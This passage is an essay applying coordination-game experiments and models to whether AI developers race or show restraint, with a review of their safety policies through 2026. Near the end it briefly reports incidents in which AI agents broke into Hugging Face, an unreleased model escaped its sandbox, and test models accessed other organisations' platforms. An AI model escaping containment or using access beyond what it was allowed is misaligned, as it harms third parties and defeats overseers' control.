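| 15, then 25, then 15 | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Groups responded to the current payoffs, with little sign that their earlier behaviour influenced them. Groups that had just shown almost complete restraint soon raced once the lone racer's payoff rose to 30. Groups that had been racing almost all the time switched to restraint when that payoff fell to 10.

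Duffy and Fehr also asked players how many of the other nine they expected to show restraint. These forecasts changed with the payoff, before anyone had seen a round of the new game. When the lone racer's payoff rose from 10 to 30, players who had just seen almost universal restraint expected only 49 per cent of the others to show restraint, and 40 per cent did. When it fell from 30 to 10, players who had seen almost only racing expected 89 per cent to show restraint, and 90 per cent did. In the two games with closer payoffs, players expected about 43 per cent restraint after the rise from 15 to 25 and 58 per cent after the fall.

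Even in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, a history of restraint didn't make players more likely to restrain. When the lone racer's payoff was 30, 40 per cent of players restrained in the first round after the switch, compared with 60 per cent of those who began the session with that game. When the payoff was 25, the figures were 28 and 43 per cent.

Duffy and Fehr identify two exceptions, both groups that carried racing from one game to the other, but neither is strong evidence of precedent. In one group, only one of the ten players chose restraint in the first round of the session, compared with four to seven in the other groups that began with a prisoner's dilemma. Its members may have been less cooperative people. The other group learned to race in the stag hunt and then raced in the prisoner's dilemma, but every other group raced in that game too. The clearest sign of precedent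 in this group is that only one member chose restraint in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with three or four in the groups that had learned restraint.

### Starting again in the running example

The previous game mattered little, but the first round of the new one was informative. Eight groups played the game with the running example's payoffs, and four of them played it twice. The table sorts these twelve stages by how many of the ten players chose restraint in the first round.

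| Restrained in first round | Stages | Average restraint over each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 7 | 80 to 99% |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 24%, 71% and 78% |
| 4 of 10 | 2 | 9% and 11% |

In the first section's model, all ten developers end up restrained only if at least seven start that way. In the experiment, groups that started with eight restrained players stayed restrained, and those with four soon raced. Some groups with seven stayed restrained and others raced, because each player met one random partner per round and a few unlucky meetings could make restraint look worse than it was.

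On average, 75 per cent of players showed restraint in the first round when this was their first game, and 68 per cent did so after a prisoner's dilemma. The difference could easily be due to chance. But if a bad precedent really stopped one in ten of the players who would otherwise have shown restraint, it could decide the outcome for a group close to the threshold.

The design may have encouraged players to disregard the past. They saw both payoff tables in advance, one in red and one in black, and may have thought the experimenters expected them to respond to the change of game. Duffy and Fehr can't rule this out, but they point out that players who switched to a game behaved much like players who started with it and so had no change to respond to.

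### Keeping the same partner and the same numbers

An earlier paper, *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency* (Camerer and Knez, 2000), found a large effect of precedent in the prisoner's dilemma. Players first chose numbers from 1 to 7 in a minimum-effort game. The same partners then played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which 7 was full cooperation and 1 full defection. Of the players who had coordinated on the best outcome in the first game, 71 per cent chose full cooperation, compared with 15 per cent of players in pairs with no earlier experience.

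Familiarity between players can't explain most of this difference. When pairs played the prisoner's dilemma twice, without playing the other game first, only 30 per cent chose full cooperation at the start of the second series. Selection might explain some of it, because the 71 per cent includes only players who had coordinated well. But in earlier experiments with the minimum-effort game, twelve of fourteen pairs reached the best outcome, so counting only players who coordinated well would probably exclude few pairs.

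Keeping the same partner also makes cooperation more worthwhile. Two players who cooperate fully for five rounds earn $10.50 each, while a player who defects from the start against a partner who cooperates once and then retaliates earns $8.70. In Duffy and Fehr's groups, a player had a one-in-nine chance of meeting the same partner in the next round and would not have recognised them.

The effect largely disappeared when Camerer and Knez kept only the choices 1, 4 and 7 and renumbered them 1, 2 and 3. Players may therefore have learned "choose 7" rather than a general rule of cooperation, although this version also had fewer choices. But Cooper and Van Huyck's players carried a lesson over to a game with none of the old labels. This may be because their earlier stag hunts kept swapping the positions of the choices, so a player who remembered only which button to press would have done badly.

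In Myung's (2009) *Improving Coordination and Cooperation Through Competition*, groups that had coordinated better in a minimum-effort game cooperated more in a later prisoner's dilemma, which is further evidence that lessons carry over between games.

### Habits that outlast the incentive

A precedent can also change how people prefer to behave, separately from what they expect of others. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand had some people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas whose rules favoured cooperation, while others played versions that favoured defection. Everyone then played several games once each with anonymous partners, including a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to the group, and a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another.

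People who came from the cooperative environment were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can we create a culture of cooperation?* (2015). Expectations can't explain the generosity in the dictator game, because the recipient has no choice to make. Cooper and Van Huyck therefore interpret the result as people carrying over a norm of kindness, not an equilibrium.

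Bad conduct can also spread between decisions. Goerg, Himmler and König's *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (2024) reports laboratory and field experiments in which, under some conditions, people who saw someone break a norm in one situation went on to break different norms elsewhere. This suggests that a rival's broken promise on one matter might weaken a company's restraint on another.

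### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Partners | Labels | Change in payoffs | Does cooperating stop being the best reply to cooperation in a single round? | Did cooperation carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and Van Huyck, between stag hunts | Rotating within a group of eight | Swapped at random | Large, every round | No | Yes |
| Cooper and Van Huyck, stag hunts to number game | Same group of eight | New | New payoff table | No | Partly |
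| Duffy and Fehr, stag hunt to prisoner's dilemma | Random within a group of ten | Same | One payoff | Yes | No |
| Camerer and Knez | Same partners | Same, or renumbered | New payoff table | Yes | Yes with the same numbers, hardly at all with new ones |
| Peysakhovich and Rand | Anonymous | New | New games | Yes | Partly |

The size of the payoff change explains little about whether cooperation carries over. Cooperation survived large changes in the stag hunts but collapsed when Duffy and Fehr changed one payoff. That change made racing the better reply to restraint in any single round. Cooperation can survive this if players know they will meet the same partner again, as in Camerer and Knez's experiment. Anonymous players who change partners every round have to rely on the whole group.

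Peysakhovich and Rand's results seem to contradict this, because anonymous players kept some of their generosity when it no longer paid. But they tested whether people with different histories behaved differently at all, whereas Duffy and Fehr tested whether a whole group stayed at its old equilibrium. A habit could make some people more generous and still be too weak to keep a group of ten from racing. Duffy and Fehr also find signs of such individual differences. When a stag hunt turned into a prisoner's dilemma, players who had cooperated in the first round of the session were about 26 to 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate, after controlling for their beliefs. How much cooperation they had met in the stag hunt made no reliable difference.

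These explanations are tentative because the experiments differ in several ways. A cleaner test would repeat Duffy and Fehr's switch with fixed partners and change nothing else.

### When the next decision has higher stakes

Suppose AI developers have a record of restraint on minor releases and now face a decision about a much more powerful model. If every payoff in the running example grows tenfold, the threshold share stays at two-thirds and restraint is still the best reply to restraint, so the precedent has a reasonable chance of carrying over. But the payoffs may grow unevenly, with most of the increase going to a developer that races alone.

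| Lone racer's payoff in the running example | Threshold share | Restraint in the matching game of Duffy and Fehr |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99 to 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 63 to 68% |
| 3.5 | 80% | Not tested |
| 3.9 | 95% | Not tested |
| 5 | None | 5 to 12% |
| 6 | None | 7 to 11% |

If the lone racer's payoff were 3.5, a record that led developers to expect 75 per cent restraint would no longer be enough to sustain it. If the payoff were above 4, restraint could last only through the threat of later retaliation, and a record from easier decisions might be little help in predicting whether that threat would work. A higher risk of accidents could have the opposite effect by lowering the lone racer's payoff. Developers that had raced before might then restrain themselves, as the students did when that payoff fell to 10 cents.

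These experiments are a weak guide to companies because the stakes were small, as they were in the earlier ones. The students could also see every payoff on a screen and knew that everyone else had the same table. A developer doesn't know exactly what it would get from racing alone, so it may rely more on precedent than the students did. Like the pairs in Camerer and Knez, it knows who its rivals are and expects to face them again. But those pairs had a shared history, while a new company entering the industry wasn't there when its rivals built their record of restraint.

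## What can move a group from racing to restraint, or back?

When all developers race, none has a reason to stop alone. In the running example, a developer that is the only one to restrain itself gets 0 instead of 2, and in the group of ten, restraint is the better choice only once seven of the nine others practise it. Moving the group to restraint therefore requires changing what developers expect of each other or what they earn by racing. The easier such a change is, the less the industry's first choices matter in the long run.

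### A leader everyone can see

At the 1995 Rugby World Cup, Nelson Mandela wore the South African team's jersey, long a symbol of apartheid, when he presented the team with the trophy. *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2015) treats gestures like this as a way for one visible person to change what a whole society expects.

In one model, people act one after another. Each chooses once whether to cooperate, and that choice applies in a coordination game with the person before and another with the person after. Only the next person gets information about an ordinary player's choice, and that information may be wrong. A few players are prominent, so everyone after them sees exactly what they chose. Some players always cooperate and some never do, regardless of what they expect others to do.

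Suppose that AI developers release major models one after another, and that each gets the running example's payoffs against its predecessor and its successor, weighted equally. A developer should then restrain itself if the probability that its predecessor did and the probability that its successor will average at least two-thirds. Suppose also that 5 per cent of developers always restrain themselves, 5 per cent always race, and the clearest possible news is ten times as likely after one choice as after the other.

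With identical payoffs, the last visible act decides whether a group races or shows restraint. If a prominent developer has just raced, the next one races too, because even a 95 per cent chance of restraint from its successor brings the average for its predecessor and successor to only 48 per cent. The developer after that starts with a 5 per cent estimate that its predecessor held back. The best possible news raises that estimate to 34 per cent and the average to at most 65 per cent, so it also races, as do those who follow. If the prominent developer had shown restraint instead, the worst possible news about an ordinary predecessor would lower the estimate from 95 to 66 per cent, but the average would still be 80 per cent and restraint would continue.

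A prominent developer can also deliberately end a race. Since everyone will see its restraint, it can expect its successor to follow with 95 per cent probability. If it gives equal weight to its predecessor and successor, it must also be 38 per cent sure that its predecessor held back, but the best news supports only 34 per cent. If it puts 60 per cent of the weight on its successor, it needs to be only 24 per cent sure, and good news can make it confident enough to hold back. A developer that gives more weight to its successor is therefore more likely to hold back first.

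The effect fades if news about ordinary developers is too revealing. Suppose the worst news is a hundred times as likely after racing as after restraint. A developer that receives it sees only a 16 per cent chance that its predecessor showed restraint, the average falls to 55 per cent, and the developer races. Later developers know this may have happened, so they read doubtful news more pessimistically and expect their successors to do the same. Acemoglu and Jackson show that cooperation then declines steadily with distance from the leader's act. Better information helped developers hold to a joint pace in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but here it makes restraint more fragile.

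A weakness of this account of leadership is that Acemoglu and Jackson concentrate on the equilibrium with the most cooperation, where people follow a leader if they can. With equal weights, the leader's immediate successor will hold back only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the developer after it will too. If everyone expects racing to resume after the gesture, that chance is 5 per cent, and racing does resume. A visible act gives everyone an occasion to change their expectations together, but each must still believe that the others will change theirs. Acemoglu and Jackson make a similar point about policy in VoxEU's *How cooperation evolves*, writing that an amnesty for past misconduct works only if people widely understand and believe it.

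### Promises that cost nothing

A developer could announce that it will hold back. Aumann's objection is that a developer planning to race would promise the same, because it too gains if its rival holds back.

The objection depends on whether a hare hunter gains when the partner hunts stag. In the stag hunt that Cooper and colleagues used in 1992, hunting hare paid 800 points whatever the partner did, so a hare hunter gained nothing by lying. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared that game with one in which a hare hunter got 900 points if the partner hunted stag and 700 if not. Players announced their intentions to each other at the same time and then chose freely.

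In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had only one player in each pair send a written message. One of his games paid 90, 50, 80 and 70, which are the running example's payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2 multiplied by ten, with 50 added to each. The table includes the 1992 results as Charness reports them.

| Experiment | Who sent messages | Does a hare hunter gain from the partner's trust? | Threshold share | Both hunted stag, no messages | Both hunted stag, with messages |
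|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 80% | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both | No | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | No | 80% | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Both | Yes | 88% | 6% | 19% |
| Charness | One player | Yes | 67% | 21% | 84% |
| Charness, with the payoffs of the row above his | One player | Yes | 88% | Not tested | 84% |

Messages raised efficient play in every comparison, so Aumann's conclusion is too strong. But they raised it much less in the game in the fourth row, where his objection applies. In that game, both players promised to hunt stag 130 times, and both kept their word only 32 of those times. In the game where lying gained nothing, both kept their word 137 out of 148 times.

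The last row is puzzling because Charness used the same payoffs and found efficient play in 84 per cent of cases. He suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust a written message more than one sent by computer, or that his students in Barcelona may have expected more of each other than those in Manchester did. Two-way messages worked better than one-way messages in 1992, so the first explanation is doubtful unless it applies only where players have a motive to lie.

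Whether promises work also depends partly on expectations. In Charness's three stag hunts, about 94 per cent of senders who promised to hunt stag did so, so it was best for receivers to believe the promise and for senders to keep it. In Clark and colleagues' second game, only about half of players hunted stag after both had promised to, well short of the 88 per cent that would have justified trust. Either pattern can sustain itself, and a group with a history of broken promises may gain little from talking.

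The timing of messages also matters. In one of Charness's games, efficient play fell from 88 to 38 per cent when senders had to choose their action before writing the message, with some groups settling on stag and others on hare. Without messages, efficient play was 13 per cent. A developer that decides how fast to go before announcing its intentions is in the same position as these senders.

Messages hardly increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but only about one in ten of them did, and both players cooperated in just 2 per cent of cases. Promises alone are therefore unlikely to stop a race if a lone racer does better than it would under joint restraint. A rival's past actions may be better evidence of what it will do. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* finds that reports of a partner's previous action are more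 effective than messages in games where talk should not be credible.

### How large must a committed minority be?

Another way out is for some developers to practise restraint whatever the others do, until the others join them. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, members met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money if they matched and losing some if they did not. After a group had settled on a name, people working with the researchers joined and always used a different one.

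In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others were using it. In one pair of groups, the new name failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

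A quarter of the group could be enough to change the name because players saw only their own partners' choices. A player who knew everyone's choices would switch only if at least half the group used the new name. Centola and colleagues' model assumes that each player remembers about twelve past meetings and chooses the name that would have matched most often. When only a quarter of the group uses the new name, a few players still happen to meet it six or seven times in twelve. They switch, which makes other players more likely to meet it that often and switch too. In the model, the tipping point for a large group is 24.3 per cent.

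A race with a two-thirds threshold is harder to tip into restraint because the two conventions are not equally attractive. Restraint is a player's best reply only when more than eight of twelve partners are restrained, rather than more than six. With the rest of the model unchanged, the share committed to restraint must be about 43 per cent to tip the group. Five racing partners in twelve are enough to make racing the best reply, and a minority of about 10 per cent committed to racing can undo universal restraint.

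Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent threshold to hold everywhere. They find that a bias towards the old convention raises it only slightly, but the disadvantage of restraint in the running example is evidently larger than the bias they considered. Their confederates also lost nothing by staying committed. If four of ten developers held back while the other six raced, each of the four would get 1.33 per round instead of the 2.33 it could get by racing. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes the general point that moving first often leaves people worse off, even when others share their reasons to change.

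In an experiment published in 2021, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler tested whether groups would abandon a norm that had become harmful. The players' preferences shifted gradually until most would have gained from a new norm, but anyone who acted differently from the others lost money. Many groups kept the old norm. It often survived even when players could set the cost of nonconformity themselves, because they set that cost too high. Most groups abandoned the norm when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. This suggests that AI developers' private wishes to slow down, however common, may have little effect until each developer knows that the others share them.

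### Starting with a small group

In earlier experiments with the minimum-effort game, where the lowest effort in the group limits everyone's payoff, nearly all large groups failed to coordinate efficiently, while pairs usually succeeded. So in 2006 Roberto Weber started with pairs, let them establish high effort, and then added newcomers who knew the group's history. Some of these groups coordinated efficiently at sizes where groups that started large had failed.

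The running example is more forgiving than Weber's game, but growth is also riskiest in its early stages. Suppose that newcomers race in their first round and then choose the best reply. Two restrained developers cannot add one such newcomer without losing their norm, because each would see one racer among its two rivals and start racing too. Three can add one, five can add two and seven can add three. A group could therefore grow from three to four, five, seven and then ten developers and keep its norm. To grow from two to three, it needs a newcomer that already expects restraint, and knowledge of the group's history can create that expectation.

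This method requires control over who is in the game. In Weber's experiment, future members did not affect the pairs' payoffs until they joined. In an industry of ten developers, those outside a safety pact are already racing, which lowers its members' payoffs. If three developers formed a pact and the other seven ignored it, each member would get 0.89 per round instead of the 2.22 it could get by racing. A small pact can grow only if its members compete mainly with each other, or if something else covers their losses in the meantime.

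### Changing the payoffs for a while

A penalty lowers the threshold directly. If every racer pays f, racing yields 3 − f against restraint and 2 − f against racing, and the threshold share becomes

p = (2 − f)/3

At f = 0.5, the threshold is one-half, so any penalty above 0.5 makes restraint risk-dominant. The table shows the effect for ten developers.

| Penalty on racing | Threshold share | Restrained rivals (of nine) needed before a racer switches | Simultaneous lapses that universal restraint can survive |
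|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 33% | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 2 | 7 |
| Above 2 | None | 0 | 9 |

Making restraint risk-dominant does not end a race that is already under way. With a penalty of 0.6, a developer whose nine rivals all race still gets 1.4 by racing and 0 by holding back. If nobody's expectations change, the penalty has to exceed 2 to end the race, more than four times what risk dominance requires. The 0.6 penalty still makes it easier to end the race through a pledge or a leader, because developers then need only believe that their rivals are a little less than 50 per cent likely to hold back.

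The larger penalty can be temporary. If racing carries a penalty of 2.1 for one round, all ten developers switch to restraint and none incurs the penalty. When it ends, each developer sees nine restrained rivals and gets 4 by continuing or 3 by racing, so restraint can last without the penalty. A reward of 2.1 for restraint would change the developers' choices in the same way, but somebody would have to pay it to all ten.

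Jordi Brandts and David Cooper found this kind of persistence in an experiment published in 2006. Small groups played a minimum-effort game in which the bonus for coordinating was low at first, and effort usually collapsed. When the researchers raised the bonus, many groups recovered, and large increases worked no better than small ones. When the bonus fell again, the groups that had recovered mostly kept up their effort. The increase seems to have helped mainly by giving everyone an occasion to try again, which would explain why its size didn't matter.

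Duffy and Fehr's groups, by contrast, went back to racing as soon as a lone racer's payoff rose again. That change returned them to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing was the better reply in any single round. In Brandts and Cooper's game, high effort was still the best reply to high effort after the bonus fell. A temporary incentive can therefore have a lasting effect only if restraint is an equilibrium once the incentive ends.

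### Penalties for those who break a pledge

An authority that does not know how dangerous a technology is may penalise racing that does little harm. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares two kinds of penalty in the AI race model described earlier. In that model's middle range of risk, unsafe conduct spreads even though developers would all earn more by being safe.

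The first kind of sanction applies to every unsafe developer. It slows both the offender and the developer that imposes it (Han 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). These sanctions reduce unsafe conduct when risk is in the middle range. At lower risks, they also suppress fast development that would have benefited the developers, which Han calls over-regulation. Han and his colleagues reported in 2021 that rewarding safe developers can avoid this side effect in several scenarios.

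Under the second kind, developers may pledge to be safe, and sanctions fall only on those who break the pledge. This greatly reduces unsafe conduct in the middle range. It also largely avoids over-regulation, because developers can decline to pledge when speed is better for them all. Some might pledge without meaning to comply. Han reports that, in related models of cooperation, a large enough compensation payment drives out these developers, and that pledges produce more cooperation than punishment without a prior agreement.

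In the running example, signing a conditional agreement can be safer than holding back alone. Suppose the agreement takes effect only if both developers sign, and then imposes a fine of more than 2 on any signatory that races. A developer that signs alone loses nothing because it isn't bound. If both sign, restraint is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, and each gets 4. The same agreement works in the prisoner's dilemma where a lone racer gets 5.

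With ten developers in the stag hunt, the agreement could take effect once seven had signed, because the other three would then earn more by joining. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of those three would get 4.33 by continuing to race, compared with 4 if all ten held back. Every developer there would rather stay out than sign, so the agreement would have to require all ten to sign.

Han's results depend on someone being able to detect a broken pledge and enforce the penalty. Han also measures benefits by what developers earn, and a disaster in the model harms only the developers who took the risk. If disasters also harmed the public, some fast development would no longer count as beneficial, and universal penalties would look better. Han acknowledges that the data needed to estimate the risk usually do not exist early in a technology's development.

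### What one racer can do to restraint

If one of ten restrained developers starts racing, the other nine still see eight restrained rivals, so they stay restrained. The defector's payoff falls from 4 to 3, which gives it reason to stop racing. A new company that enters and races does no more damage, and ten restrained developers would stay restrained even if four such companies entered at once. If one developer races permanently, perhaps because its owners care only about being first, the other nine can withstand two more lapses instead of three.

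This resilience depends on three features of the example. First, each developer sees what all the others do. If developers instead judge the industry from a dozen recent encounters, as in Centola and colleagues' model, permanent racers can undo restraint in a large group when they make up about 10 per cent of it, the same share as one racer among ten developers. Some developers will happen to deal with racers often enough to conclude that racing is common.

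It also matters whether a breach is public. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, developers with a norm of restraint forgive bad news about an ordinary rival, since it may be false, but with the numbers used above they do not forgive a breach that everyone has seen. The next developer races in response, even if it would expect its own successor to hold back. One public breach by a well-known company could therefore do more harm than several that remain rumours.

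The example also treats all developers as equally important. Suppose one leading company matters to each of its rivals as much as w ordinary competitors do. That company can end restraint far more easily than it can establish it. If it races while the others hold back, racing becomes their best reply once w exceeds 4. When the others are already racing, w must exceed 16 before the leader's restraint makes restraint their best reply.

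Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, are more optimistic about inequality. They simulated the race model on networks of up to about a thousand developers. The results were nearly the same whether developers competed with everyone or each with the same number of neighbours, but unsafe conduct became much less common over almost the whole range of risks when a few developers had many more competitors than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence an entire industry by concentrating on a few participants.

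Frontier developers may not fit that picture, because there are few of them and most compete directly with all the others. The simulated developers also copy successful neighbours, whereas those in the running example work out a best reply. Still, in both results, if one company carries much more weight than its rivals, its conduct matters more than the number of companies on either side.

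## What does the record of AI developers show?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have promised restraint, made some of those promises conditional on what their rivals do, and then, after a run of security incidents in 2026, called for a common slowdown. They may have been reacting to one another, but they may also have faced the same danger at the same time, answered to the same governments, or found that caution was good for business.

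| Reason for changing course | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Rivals' conduct | A company moves soon after a rival, copies the specific measure and drops it if the rival does |
| A shared shock | Companies move at about the same time, whoever goes first, and go back once they have fixed the problem |
| Governments | Companies move before a summit or a threatened law, and do about as much as officials ask |
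| Commercial interest | Companies adopt precautions that are cheap or attract customers, and drop the expensive ones |

Several of these reasons can lie behind the same decision.

### Restraint spread while it was cheap

Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, and again in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advanced faster than the safeguards.

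Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework within a few months, in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that both companies had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, which understates Google DeepMind's delay.

By then governments were asking for such policies too. The British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before the AI summit it held in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before that summit. OpenAI's quick adoption of a similar design looks like imitation, but the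 summit could explain Google DeepMind's timing at least as well as imitation does. Internal drafts showing when and why each company started work would help to establish whether it was imitating other developers or responding to governments.

Developers did not have to give up much at this stage, because a promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a model triggers it. When Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards, in May 2025, it found that it could do so alone and at reasonable cost. In the running example, if a developer that held back alone received 1.9 instead of 0, the threshold share would be 9 per cent instead of 67, and a developer would hardly need to trust its rivals. The spread of frameworks shows that developers will copy a precaution that demands little of them, which is weak evidence that they would copy one that demands a lot.

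### What the companies wrote about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change.

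Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped its general pledge to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet. It contains three commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments refer to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

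| Company | Condition about rivals | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but keeps them "more protective than the other AI developer" |
| Anthropic | "Clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
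| Anthropic | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Delays until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
| Anthropic | One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay" |

These clauses show strategic complementarity directly, since both companies state in writing that how careful they will be depends on how careful their rivals are. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry contain a less obvious case. They would match a developer's protection against model theft to the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to defend against one another, so each new member could make restraint easier for the rest.

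The clauses also make restraint more fragile than in the ten-developer example, where it survives three lapses. One careless rival is enough to let OpenAI lower its safeguards, or to release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors. If Anthropic had nine relevant competitors, each independently 90 per cent likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all nine had them would be only 39 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for three competitors. Developers that follow such rules are playing something close to the minimum-effort game, in which large groups of students soon fell to the lowest level of effort.

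OpenAI's rule does limit how far safety standards can fall. If every developer but one followed it, they could all lower their standards towards that one developer's level, but not below it.

Anthropic's promises to delay cover two extremes, when it is far ahead and when all its relevant competitors are demonstrably careful. A race is most likely when several companies are close together and none is sure how careful the others are, but the commitments about competitors require no delay in that situation.

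A promise to be careful if everyone else is makes sense in a stag hunt. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can easily make the same promise if it expects that nobody will be able to show that the others are being careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are. A company that meant its promise would pay to find out what its rivals were doing and to demonstrate its own precautions. Anthropic says it intends to invest in such demonstrations.

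### Why did Anthropic change its policy?

Anthropic explains giving up its pledge mainly as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused alone, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore acted on what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had taken advantage of a pause.

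It also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for joint action. American politics had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest standard for protecting models from theft to be "currently not possible".

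The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this oversimplifies but "doesn't seem wrong". Competitive pressure and the collective problem are hard to separate as explanations, because both predict that Anthropic would keep the safeguards it could maintain alone and stop promising the rest. A better test is a precaution that is burdensome but works whatever rivals do, such as keeping complete records of how a company's own AI systems take part in its research. A company concerned only with the collective problem would still commit to that. Version 3.0 includes such record-keeping, but only in a roadmap of public goals that Anthropic says "are not hard commitments", so the evidence is mixed.

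Mowshowitz also reports a worry that other developers will see no reason to make a commitment that Anthropic can't make. The change may well have led developers to expect less of each other's pledges. But a pledge does little to reassure rivals if they expect the company to break it, and a conditional pledge is easier to keep. Anthropic says it could have made its old policy easy to comply with by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. The new approach lasted at least until July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, still with an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

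### A summer of incidents

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but it committed no company to slow down. Its stated reason was that AI might soon speed up its own development, a prospect all the companies faced.

One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Such a common understanding helped groups abandon a harmful norm in the experiment by Andreoni and his colleagues. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate now, rather than wait for the government.

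The same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed other organisations' online platforms.

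These incidents were a shared shock that could have changed the game's payoffs. A developer that thinks its own models may escape and attack other companies expects to gain less from racing, even if it wins. That lowers the threshold share, as a penalty on racing would.

### Nine hours in September

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to pace itself. About an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the details needed work but the direction was correct. These times come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

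The order of events fits the theory that one prominent player's visible act changes what everyone expects. But OpenAI had begun to change course before the essay. It had paused training in August, and Altman had told an interviewer the day before the essay that the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. An Anthropic researcher had also just resigned, warning about the dangers of AI, and members of Congress were demanding action less than two months before an election. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

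Altman's promise about evaluators is better evidence that one company responded to another. Amodei planned to give outside evaluators office space, badges and company laptops. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The shared shock can explain why both wanted to look more careful, but not easily why they chose the same unusual measure on the same day.

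Agreement about pace was much vaguer. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks. Neither he nor the others specified a speed.

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, a limit that resembles Anthropic's clause about being in the lead. If that lead were six months, American companies could together give up at most six months. He also ranked possible agreements with authoritarian countries from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses; tests before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a general slowdown or pause. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. This makes partial restraint easier to agree on,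 because a country that complies alone loses less.

### Does restraint protect the leaders?

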